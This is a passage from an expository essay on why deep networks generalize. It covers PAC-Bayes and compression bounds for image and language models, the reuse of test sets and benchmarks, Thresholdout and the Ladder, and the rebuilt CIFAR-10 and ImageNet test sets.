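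For networks, P and Q usually each assign a bell curve to every weight. If the two curves have the same width, a weight adds 1/2 to the divergence when its average has moved by one standard deviation, and nothing when it has not moved. If the averages match but Q's curve is one-tenth as wide as P's, the weight adds about 1.8. A network with a million parameters can therefore have a small divergence if most of them stay near their starting point and need little precision. Making Q wider reduces the divergence but adds noise to the weights, which raises the training error unless the network tolerates it.

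### The first informative bounds

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) turned this into a procedure in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST digits to distinguish 0–4 from 5–9.

1. They trained plain networks of 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters with stochastic gradient descent.
2. They centred the prior on the random weights from which training had started. Those weights do not depend on the data. They chose the prior's width from a list fixed in advance, with a share of the failure probability for each item.
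3. They gave every weight its own average and its own amount of noise, then adjusted all of these by gradient descent to make the bound itself as small as possible.

The results for the networks with the lowest and highest bounds, and for one trained on random labels, were:

| Parameters | Labels | Divergence | Bound on error (per cent) | Test error of the noisy network | Test error of the original network |
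|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 471,000 | true | 5,144 | 16.1 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 2,384,000 | true | 8,558 | 22.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 472,000 | random | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3 | 50.8 |

A divergence of 5,144 corresponds to about 930 bytes, while the network's raw weights take up nearly two million. The bound is still about five times the measured error, even with a sharper form of the theorem that compares training error and risk as if they were the biases of two coins. When the training error is close to zero, the penalty in that form is roughly KL/n instead of √(KL/2n). For the first network, the two penalties are 9 and 22 percentage points, respectively.

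### Compressing image networks

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used file size instead. Engineers already had tools that shrink networks to fit on phones by deleting most of the weights and rounding the rest to a few shared values. Zhou and colleagues applied such tools to LeNet-5, an early image network with 431,000 parameters, and deleted all but 1.5 per cent of its weights. Allowing for the noise that the remaining weights could tolerate reduced the effective size to 6.2 kilobytes, and the bound on the MNIST error was 46 per cent.

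For ImageNet they compressed MobileNet, a network designed for phones, from 5.9 megabytes to an effective 350 kilobytes. The noisy, compressed network correctly classified 65 per cent of the training photographs, and the pruned network 60 per cent of new ones. The bound on its error was 96.5 per cent. Random guessing among a thousand classes is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time, so the bound proves that the network learned something, but it is far above the measured error of about 40 per cent. The square-root formula would have given a bound of 123 per cent.

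Zhou and colleagues also proved a converse: if a method overfits on average, its predictors must take many bits to describe. They illustrated this with 56-layer networks trained on partly random CIFAR-10 labels. Removing half the weights barely changed any network's training accuracy, but when more were removed, accuracy fell faster in networks trained on a larger share of random labels.

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) obtain much smaller files by restricting training. They start from random weights θ₀ and allow only weights of the form θ = θ₀ + Aw, where w is a short list of numbers and A is a fixed random table that spreads them over all the weights. A random number generator can recreate θ₀ and A, so the file needs to contain only w. They round each number in w to one of a few learned values and give common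 values shorter codes. A longer w fits the training data better but makes the file longer, so they search for the length of w that gives the best bound.

Their best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes. The bounds on the error, in per cent, were:

| Data | Guessing | Prior fixed without the data | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 90 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
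| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds of photograph) | 99 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

Compressed size also reflected the structure of the data. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, had a lower error bound on CIFAR-10 than a perceptron with as many parameters. After the researchers shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network's bound was higher than the perceptron's. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100 per cent.

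*Position*, the 2025 paper on fragile generalization measures, examined the two parts of these bounds separately. The compressed network's training error was large and rose towards the test error as the sample grew. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data. This is less surprising than the large training error, because a list w of fixed length takes up about the same space however large the sample is. The large training error affects what the bound can explain. The puzzle was why networks with almost no training error predict well, but much of the bound's tightness comes from a compressed network that fits the training data less closely.

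### Priors that have seen part of the data

The bounds in the last column of the table are much lower, including 16.6 per cent for CIFAR-10. To get them, Lotfi and colleagues split the training data in two. They trained an ordinary network on the first part, centred the prior on that network, and used only the second part to compute the bound. This is valid because the prior does not depend on the data used in the bound.

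They also explain its weakness, which is that the bound limits only what the network learns from the second part of the data. When they optimized it, the divergence fell almost to zero, so nearly all the learning had taken place in the prior. The bound then amounts to Hoeffding's inequality applied to a finished network and a holdout set. Lotfi and colleagues found that this simple calculation matched or beat earlier bounds with data-dependent priors. Such a bound certifies a good network, but so would a test set, and the bound doesn't show why the first stage of training worked. Lotfi and colleagues therefore base their explanations on the other column, where the CIFAR-10 bound is 58.2 per cent.

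An intermediate option is to start from a network trained on different data. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 bound is 35.1 per cent. This bound accounts for everything the network learned from CIFAR-10, but not for what it learned from ImageNet.

### Language models

Text poses two problems for these bounds. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and its usual loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, because the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The tokens of a text also depend on one another, so they are not i.i.d.

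In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues solved the first problem by *prediction smoothing*, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, also use. They mix the model's probabilities with a uniform guess over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V.

With V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, no token has a probability below one in 500,000, so the loss never exceeds 18.9 bits. Smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. The bound multiplies the complexity term by the range of the loss, which is 18.8 bits here, so the 24-point gap of the 1,000-byte example becomes 4.4 bits. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits. A smaller α distorts the predictions less but widens the range of the loss.

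For the second problem, they treated each sequence of tokens as one example and drew sequences at random from the collection. This makes the sequences independent, even though the tokens within each one are not. But n is now the number of sequences, which is far smaller than the number of tokens, and the guarantee applies to the collection the sequences were drawn from.

Later papers, including *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) and *Larger Language Models Provably Generalize Better* (Finzi and colleagues, 2025), treat each token as a data point. The standard method for dependent data compares each token's loss with its expected value given the preceding text. The difference has an expected value of zero whatever that text is, and the sum of these differences obeys an inequality of the same form as Hoeffding's. The resulting guarantee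 covers fresh next tokens in the contexts that occurred in training, which is weaker than a guarantee about new documents.

Wilson reports that such bounds are informative for models with billions of parameters and can become tighter as models grow. He adds that Finzi and colleagues connect them to the known relation between model size, data and loss. Developers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, if each parameter needs 4 bits, the square-root term is √(4 × 0.693 / 40), or 26 per cent of the loss range, for a model of any size. Larger models can then have better bounds only if their training loss is lower, if they need fewer bits per parameter, or if their losses vary less and the bound uses a sharper inequality that takes this into account.

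The evidence for image networks is mixed. Wilson also cites the 2022 paper by Lotfi and colleagues for bounds that tighten as networks grow. But that paper lists as a limitation that its bounds give stronger guarantees for networks with fewer parameters, although larger ones tend to predict better.

### Small changes to a model that already exists

Files are shortest when they describe only a change to an existing model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies a common way of improving language models at mathematics and programming. The model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

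Here the model's output is random, and its distribution changes with the parameters. Zhu and colleagues move the randomness outside the model. At each step they add independent random noise of a particular shape, the *Gumbel distribution*, to the scores of all the tokens and pick the highest. This produces every token with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. For a given prompt and given noise, the answer is now a fixed function of the parameters, and the usual proof applies. With m training prompts, k answers to each and a change of C bits, the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

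(1 + 1/√k) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

For 10,000 prompts, 16 answers each and a change of 100 bits, that is 8 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues shrink the change to this size in three stages. They train a large "teacher" without restriction, then train a "student" to imitate it, which can differ from the original model only through a handful of adjustable numbers, and finally round these numbers. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of the performance of standard fine-tuning, and their changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the original model's by 9 to 51 per cent and came within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's measured accuracy.

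These results are strong for the students, but they do not cover the teachers, and they take the original model's abilities as given. They also require that the original model did not depend on the training prompts, a condition that would fail if the prompts had appeared in its pretraining data.

A *prompt*, the instruction given to a language model, can be an even shorter description of a predictor. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, treat each possible prompt as a predictor and use a language model's probability for its wording as the prior. They tested this on detecting hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and at most 160 examples. Their best bound on the error was 46.8 per cent, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2 per cent. The bounds depended heavily on the prior. For one handwritten prompt, giving the prior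 model a description of the task lowered the bound from 82 to 64 per cent, after adjustment to the same number of examples, without changing the predictor. An error estimate from a test set of 160 examples would have a margin of only 8.5 points at the same 90 per cent confidence.

### Sparse features and surrogates

Compressing a language model usually makes it worse, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derive a bound that doesn't require changing the model. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If the data use only P of the dictionary's m features, the bound's complexity term is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose those features, which is at most P ln(em/P). A further term covers the loss from replacing the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. For GPT-2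 Small and Gemma-2B, they report informative bounds from about 50,000 samples.

However, both the model and the autoencoder are fixed before the evaluation on held-out text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that a plain Hoeffding bound on the model's loss would be tighter. If 10,000 of 25,000 features are in use, counting the possible choices of features gives a margin of 44 per cent of the loss range with 50,000 samples, compared with 0.5 per cent for Hoeffding. They defend their bound on the grounds that it links generalization to the model's internal features. But the Hoeffding bound holds regardless of how many features are in use, so their bound is weak evidence that sparsity is why the model generalizes.

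Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify an unmodified network f through a simpler surrogate h that has a good bound of its own. If f is wrong on some input, then either h is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

R(f) ≤ R(h) + probability that f and h disagree.

Checking whether two predictors agree requires no labels. If the surrogate's risk is at most 10 per cent and it disagrees with the network on 300 of 10,000 fresh unlabelled photographs, the network's risk is at most about 14 per cent. Bazinet and colleagues measure this disagreement, whereas Negrea and colleagues had to know the data distribution to compare a network with its surrogate.

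The surrogate can come from PAC-Bayes, from a compressed network or from *sample compression*. Sample compression uses a predictor that can be rebuilt from a small part of the training data. The rest of the data serves as a test set, with a penalty for having chosen which part to use. If the part is 1,000 of 50,000 examples, the penalty is about 22 percentage points. Bazinet and colleagues applied the surrogate method to image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to two language models that classify product reviews. Their bounds were much tighter than earlier computable bounds for unmodified networks. If the extra data had labels, an ordinary test would be simpler, so the method is useful in practice when labels are expensive. It explains the network's success only to the extent that the surrogate's bound explains it.

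### Soft inductive bias

Wilson concludes from this line of work that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The argument relies on *soft inductive bias*, which keeps every predictor in the class but prefers some to others that fit the data equally well. A hard bias excludes predictors from the class, as a convolutional network excludes any that apply different rules to the left and right of a picture. A soft version of that bias could start from a plain perceptron and penalize it for using different filters in different places.

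Wilson cites experiments that compared a soft preference for rotational symmetry with a hard constraint. The soft preference did as well on molecules, where the symmetry is exact, and better where the symmetry was only approximate. In the countable-class bound, the prior P(h) expresses this kind of preference. The class may contain predictors that fit any noise, but their presence does not loosen the bound for a simple predictor.

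The formal measure of simplicity that Zhang and colleagues found missing in 2016 already existed, but nobody had yet shown that large networks were simple by that measure. Dziugaite and Roy write that the random-label experiments prompted their investigation. The first informative bound for CIFAR-10 with a prior that did not depend on the data came in 2022. The old theory needed no correction, but showing that it applied required new methods and measurements.

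### Which predictor a bound covers

Wilson rightly says that the countable-class bound applies to ordinary, deterministic networks. Anyone can train a network, measure its training error and the size of its file, and put both into the formula. For an ordinary file the result is vacuous, as it is for the small Inception network. The informative bounds mostly concern other predictors:

| Work | Predictor that the bound covers | What the bound takes as given |
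|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | A network with noise added to its weights | Random starting weights |
| Zhou and colleagues | A pruned and rounded network, with noise | The coding scheme |
| Lotfi and colleagues, first set of bounds | A network trained with few adjustable numbers, then rounded | Random starting weights and the network's design |
| Lotfi and colleagues, second set | The same, starting from a trained network | A network trained on part of the data |
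| Zhu and colleagues | A language model with a tiny, rounded change | The original language model |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | The unmodified language model | The whole trained model |
| Bazinet and colleagues | The unmodified network | A certified surrogate and extra data |

Wilson replies that networks with few trainable parameters often do nearly as well as the originals, and that the newest bounds for language models do not rely on such restrictions. The first point is an observation about test performance that the theorem does not establish. Stand-ins have one theoretical advantage, because Nagarajan and Kolter's negative result about two-sided bounds applies to the trained network itself and not to a stand-in.

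Wilson's main example of a tight bound is the 16.6 per cent for CIFAR-10. That bound uses a prior trained on part of the data, and Lotfi and colleagues themselves concluded that such bounds do not explain the learning in the prior. The 58.2 per cent bound is the one that supports Wilson's argument. It is well below the 90 per cent error of guessing, so compressibility explains some of the network's success, but most of the accuracy remains unexplained.

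### The cost of choosing the code

A bound is valid only if the coding scheme was fixed in advance, but researchers try many schemes and report the best. They can correct for this by adding the bits needed to identify the chosen scheme to the file size. Choosing among a thousand schemes adds only 10 bits, which raises the limit in the 1,000-byte example by less than 0.02 points. Lotfi and colleagues account for their search over settings in this way.

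Choices that nobody counts are harder to deal with. Wilson treats the network's design as part of the prior, so describing it adds nothing to C. Yet researchers developed many standard designs by testing them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If they had chosen from a known list of a million designs, the choice would add only 20 bits to C, but no such list exists. Including a full description of the design in C would be safe, but an extra 1,000 bytes would raise the limit from 24 to 33 points.

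The choice of programming language also affects the bound, because it changes the length of the file. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most the size of a program that translates between them. The bound compares the file's length with the number of training examples, not with their size in bytes, so with 50,000 examples a few kilobytes can be the difference between an informative bound and a nearly vacuous one. Wilson considers a difference of a few kilobytes negligible beside datasets of terabytes, which is correct for a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

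### Why training finds compressible networks

In all these bounds, researchers measure compressed size after training. The theorems show that a network will predict well if it has low training error and compresses to a small file, but not that training will produce such a network. Lotfi and colleagues do not claim that every network that predicts well is compressible.

Wilson's explanation is that, among all the weight settings that fit the data, far more give simple predictors than complicated ones, and the imbalance grows with the size of the network. Training would then produce a bad predictor only by bad luck or by design. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until some happened to fit the data, and these networks predicted about as well as trained ones. Training on all the examples at once also works nearly as well as training on small random batches.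 For the same network on CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues found bounds of 75.3 per cent with all the examples at once and 74.7 per cent with stochastic gradient descent.

PAC-Bayes makes this explanation precise. Let P be the distribution of randomly drawn weights, and let Q be the same distribution restricted to weights that fit all the training data. The divergence is then ln(1/p), where p is the probability that random weights fit the data. If p is e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ and there are 50,000 examples, the average risk under Q is at most about 10 per cent. *Position* reports that such a bound came close to the measured errors on two-label versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound was larger for the harder datasets and rose steadily as the share of random labels increased. A widely used PAC-Bayes measure based on the trained weights gave nearly the same value for all three datasets.

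The calculation replaces the network with a Gaussian process, because p is far too small to estimate by sampling random weights. It therefore misses any effect of the training method or of the features that the network learns. The bound applies to a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data, which may differ from the one that gradient descent returns. It also takes as given that random weights favour functions that suit photographs. Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger networks prefer simple solutions more strongly.

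## Test sets and benchmarks as the working guarantee

Developers train a deep network, measure its error on data kept out of training, and use the network if the error is low enough, without waiting for an explanation of why training finds simple solutions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, observe that most machine-learning practice relies on this split of the data rather than on formal guarantees for learning algorithms.

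A *benchmark* turns the measurement into a public contest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its four parts: a prediction problem, a fixed dataset divided into training and test data, a scoring rule and a public ranking. MNIST is a typical example. The best models now classify about 99.87 per cent of its test digits correctly, so researchers consider it solved.

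### Hardt's account

Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles of benchmarking in a 1959 thesis on reading handwritten characters, and mailed the data to other researchers. The practice spread in the late 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had funded artificial intelligence projects that promised a great deal, and it needed a way to check whether they delivered, so it began to score projects on unseen data. Hardt and Recht add that David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers had long split data into two parts, but using the same split for years as a common measure was new.

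Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes benchmarking as one simple trick. Researchers split the data into training and test sets, do anything they like with the training set, and compete to rank highest on the test set. They don't have to justify a design in advance or explain why it works. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts common complaints, including that benchmarks invite gaming and reproduce social biases, but argues that competition on leaderboards has been the main way machine learning advances.

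Hardt, who co-wrote the random-label paper, gives theory little credit for this and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to the essay, benchmarks followed no scientific principles, and any theory that supported them "was readily invalidated by how people used benchmarks in practice". Under statistical theory, the test set should have been locked away, but practitioners put it on the internet.

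The theory at issue here is the theory of the test set. Lin (2025), in *A Plea for History and Philosophy of Statistics and Machine Learning*, cites a keynote speech by Hardt and paraphrases Hardt as making a broader claim, that statistical learning theory has little to do with the actual advancement of deep learning. The abstract of the speech, *The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024), does not mention learning theory. It describes benchmarks as something researchers have used a great deal but know little about.

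Hardt admits that the success of benchmarks is an observation made in hindsight. The ImageNet contests coincided with rapid growth in data and computing power, and there was no second field without leaderboards for comparison, so we can't tell from history alone how much the contests contributed. Researchers can more easily check whether better scores meant better predictors.

### What a fresh test set guarantees

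Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a test score is a valid estimate of risk. The test data must be independent of the models, the examples must be i.i.d., and there must be enough of them. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest guarantee in learning theory, then applies to the test score.

For several models, the finite-class bound is enough. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies the bound's two-sided form to k submitted models, with n test examples in place of the training sample.

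Hardt's essay mentions a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, whose test set has 10,000 photographs. For 15,000 models fixed in advance, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is √(ln 600,000 / 20,000), or about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single model. If every paper had tested a hundred models, the margin would rise only to 3.0 points. The bound is informative here because it does not depend on the size of the networks. The same formula gave 1,900 points when the class contained every function that the small Inception network can compute.

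### When the next model depends on the last score

Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one passes the usual significance test. That colour passes by chance, like Seldin's lucky archer. Statisticians can correct for this because they know the list of colours beforehand.

Model builders have no such list. They look at a score, change the model and test again. The 15,000th model may then depend on the test set through the 14,999 earlier scores, which violates the independence condition. The finite-class bound still holds if the class contains every model they could have submitted after any possible series of scores. But a score on 10,000 photographs can take 10,001 values, so there are up to 10,001¹⁴⁹⁹⁹ possible series, and the margin rises from 2.6 percentage points to about 260.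 For k submissions and n photographs, the margin grows like √(k/n), up to a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 photographs, it passes 100 points after about 2,200 submissions.

Blum and Hardt use a simple attack to show that errors can grow this fast. Suppose each example in a competition has one of two labels, and the organizers keep the correct labels secret.

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50 per cent.
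3. For each example, submit the label that most of the remaining lists give.

Each list that survives the second step agrees with the secret labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the final list scores about 61 per cent, by the bell-curve approximation, although its author has learned nothing about how to predict the labels. In their simulation, Blum and Hardt used 12,000 labels and the scoring method of Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests. The public score, based on 4,000 of the labels, became badly biased, and the final list did no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

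Blum and Hardt cite results by Hardt and Ullman and by Steinke and Ullman on the limits of scoring methods. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can use n test examples to accurately estimate the risks of many more than n² models if each model may be chosen using the earlier estimates.

### The reusable holdout

Both remedies that Hardt helped develop work by revealing less about the test set. Dwork and colleagues proposed *Thresholdout*, a program to which the analyst must send every question about the holdout set. The analyst can still use the training set freely.

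Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points and a predictor is right on 72 per cent of the training examples. If its holdout accuracy is 70 per cent, the program returns 72, which the analyst already knew, so the analyst learns only that the two accuracies are close. If the holdout accuracy is 61 per cent, the program returns 61 plus a small random error. It can make only a fixed number of such corrections, after which it stops answering. It also adds some randomness to the threshold.

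The random errors ensure *differential privacy*, which means that replacing one holdout example hardly changes the probability of any series of answers. The analyst therefore can't fit a predictor to the peculiarities of individual examples. Differential privacy is a form of stability. Dwork and colleagues point out that older forms can fail when an analyst runs several stable algorithms in turn, each depending on the results of the last. Differential privacy still holds over such sequences, though it weakens with each step.

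They demonstrated the problem on pure noise. The data were 20,000 points with 10,000 random features each and labels decided by coin toss, split equally into training and holdout sets. A simulated analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. No classifier can be expected to be right more than half of the time on new data of this kind, but this one was over 63 per cent accurate on both sets. When the analyst consulted the holdout set through Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted it. When 20 of the features carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

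In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of corrections grows at most with the square of that size. But the constants are so restrictive that with 10,000 holdout examples and a tolerance of one percentage point, as in the experiment, the simpler of the paper's two formulas allows only one correction. Its limit on the failure probability is also above 1, which makes the guarantee vacuous. The method still worked in the experiment, where Dwork and colleagues acknowledge using lower settings than the proof requires.

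### The Ladder

A contest needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* algorithm therefore publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous record by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old record. If the step is one percentage point and the record error is 12 per cent, a model with an error of 11.5 per cent gets a score of 12, while a model with an error of 10.8 per cent gets 11, after rounding.

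The proof counts the possible histories of the contest. An error rate can fall by a full step only a limited number of times before it reaches zero, so a short list of the record-setting submissions and their scores is enough to describe the whole contest. For 15,000 submissions and a step of 6 points, this list takes at most about 370 bits, compared with some 200,000 bits for a full list of scores. The union bound over all histories then gives a margin of about 17 points for 10,000 test examples. This is informative, unlike a margin of 260 points, but most of the progress on CIFAR-10 in the 2010s would fall within it.

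The Ladder's error is at most on the order of the cube root of (log k)/n, and Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than the square root of the same quantity. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrows the gap with a randomized version whose error shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3).

Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own step size by comparing each new model with the best one so far, example by example. They tested it on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's own, because the contestants had hardly overfitted. Their scores even tended to be slightly worse on the public part of the data than on the part Kaggle had kept for the final ranking.

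### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

One contest is weak evidence about test sets that thousands of people have used for a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, therefore made new test sets for both of the main image benchmarks. They took photographs from the original sources and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers played the part of the student labellers. For ImageNet, they hired workers on the same online platform as the original team. They then tested models from about ten years of research on 2,000 new photographs for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Some of the results, with accuracy in per cent:

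| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
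| ImageNet | NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |

Every model was less accurate on the new photographs, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the drop in how often the right answer was among a model's five best guesses equaled about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, except among those with nearly equal scores.

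Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

- the *adaptivity gap*, by which reuse has made the old score too good
- the *distribution gap*, caused by differences between the old and new photographs
- random sampling error, which is only about one point here

A single model's drop does not show how much came from adaptation and how much from the distribution gap, so they compared models. If adaptation explained the drops, later models should have lost more, because researchers had developed them after many more rounds of testing on the old photographs. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. They concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause.

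That comparison depends partly on the scale. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 percentage points and the oldest method, random features, lost 12.5. But the best model's error nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent, while the error of random features did not quite double. Recht and colleagues also sketch a model in which every photograph has a difficulty and every classifier a skill, and the chance of a right answer is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of skill minus difficulty. On this scale both classifiers lost 0.45, as one would expect if the new photographs were harder. The preserved order of the models is firmer evidence because it is the same on every scale. Reuse of the test set could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, a possibility Recht and colleagues mention.

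The scores were also sensitive to the choice of pictures. In a further experiment, the researchers built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set when the new set matched it for how often hired workers had agreed with a label, 3.2 points lower when each picture had at least 70 per cent agreement, and 2.1 points higher when the set contained the pictures with the highest agreement.

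### Other contests and a deliberately different dataset

Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner test because the public and final scores come from a split of the same data, so there should be no distribution gap. A 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in over a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Researchers who rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short texts, also found no sign of overfitting.

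Hardt's group instead built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, *ImageNot* matches ImageNet only in size and number of classes. Its pictures come from a noisy crawl of the web, and the group selected them by their captions without checking the images. They then trained the well-known designs of the ImageNet period from scratch on the new data. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each one's improvement over its predecessors was similar.

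This result is about designs, whereas Recht and colleagues tested networks that had already been trained on the old data. Together they support Hardt's view that benchmark rankings, rather than scores, reliably carry over to other data. ImageNot also shows that a ranking can survive poor labels. With two possible labels, if a fifth of the test labels are wrong at random, a model with 90 per cent accuracy scores 74 per cent and a model with 80 per cent scores 68, so both scores are too low but the order is unchanged. Hardt's group proved that when labellers are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect one label for each of many examples instead of several labels for fewer examples.

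### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation, suggested by Blum and Hardt in 2015, is that researchers follow the Ladder without knowing it. If they use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the record, they learn little about the individual test photographs. This explanation depends on researchers behaving that way, but published papers usually report exact scores, including those of models that set no record.

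Recht and colleagues suggest that the models vary much less than they seem to. Researchers train nearly all of them on the same training set, by some form of stochastic gradient descent, and discard those that fit it badly. This routine may produce few enough different models for uniform convergence to hold over the test set. The experiments by Recht and colleagues did not favour either explanation.

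They noticed that the networks on CIFAR-10 shared many errors, and the SQuAD researchers later developed this into a separate explanation. If two networks are each right on 90 per cent of photographs and their errors are independent, exactly one of them will be right on 18 per cent, and the difference between their scores on 10,000 photographs will have a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points. If exactly one is right on only 4 per cent, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 points. A lucky selection of test photographs then helps both networks about equally, so it changes their scores more than their ranking. When models are similar, an analyst is also less likely to find one that happens to suit the test set.

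These explanations concern how people have behaved so far, so none of them applies to an analyst who tries to exploit the scores, as in the attack with random labels.

### A certificate without an explanation

*train test split* (2025), a blog post about these studies, quotes a summary, apparently by Recht, that calls generalization bounds "wildly conservative for machine learning practice". This is true of the bounds for reused test sets, which permit an error of 260 points, while several careful searches found almost none.

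The reliability of benchmarks therefore needs explaining in much the same way as the success of deep networks. In both cases the worst-case bound is vacuous, and the failure it allows can occur, for example when networks are trained on random labels or contestants submit random labels. Ordinary practice avoids this failure for reasons the bound does not include. Replacing learning theory with benchmarks only moves this difficulty from the training set to the test set.

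The proposed explanations are also part of learning theory. The Ladder's proof uses a union bound over short descriptions, much like the argument for compressed networks, and the explanation based on the limited variety of models relies on uniform convergence. Lin leaves open whether the science of benchmarks competes with statistical learning theory or complements it. On this evidence it mostly complements the theory, one part of which, the holdout guarantee, has been far more useful in practice than the bounds on training.

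Even a fresh test set has a narrower use than those bounds were meant to have. An engineer can use one to show that Inception predicts better than the perceptron on CIFAR-10, but explaining the difference would take a theory. Engineers can also use a test set to evaluate a design only after somebody has thought of it and trained it. Hardt describes how the field selects among ideas but doesn't try to explain why the selected ones work.

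### Language models

The evidence for stable rankings comes mostly from models trained on the same data. Developers now train language models on huge collections of internet text that outsiders can't inspect and that may include test questions with their answers. Suppose one model can answer 80 per cent of new questions and another 75 per cent. If the weaker one has memorized 30 per cent of the test, its score is 0.7 × 75 + 30, or 82.5 per cent, and it ranks first. A larger test would not help, because the test data are no longer independent of the model.

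Exact copies are only the extreme case. In his essay, Hardt compares a model that has practised similar tasks to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. He proposes training every model further on the same data for the task before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, reports that this brings model rankings into closer agreement. The method measures how good a model becomes after this training, which is what matters when choosing a model to adapt. Somebody who wants to use a model as it is may care more about its score without the extra training.

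Language models can also attempt almost any task, so benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a benchmark has five tasks and orders models by their average rank, and model A beats model B on three tasks and loses to it on the other two.

| | Tasks 1–3 | Tasks 4–5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | A, B | B, A | A 1.4, B 1.6 |
| With C added | A, B, C | B, C, A | A 1.8, B 1.6, C 2.6 |

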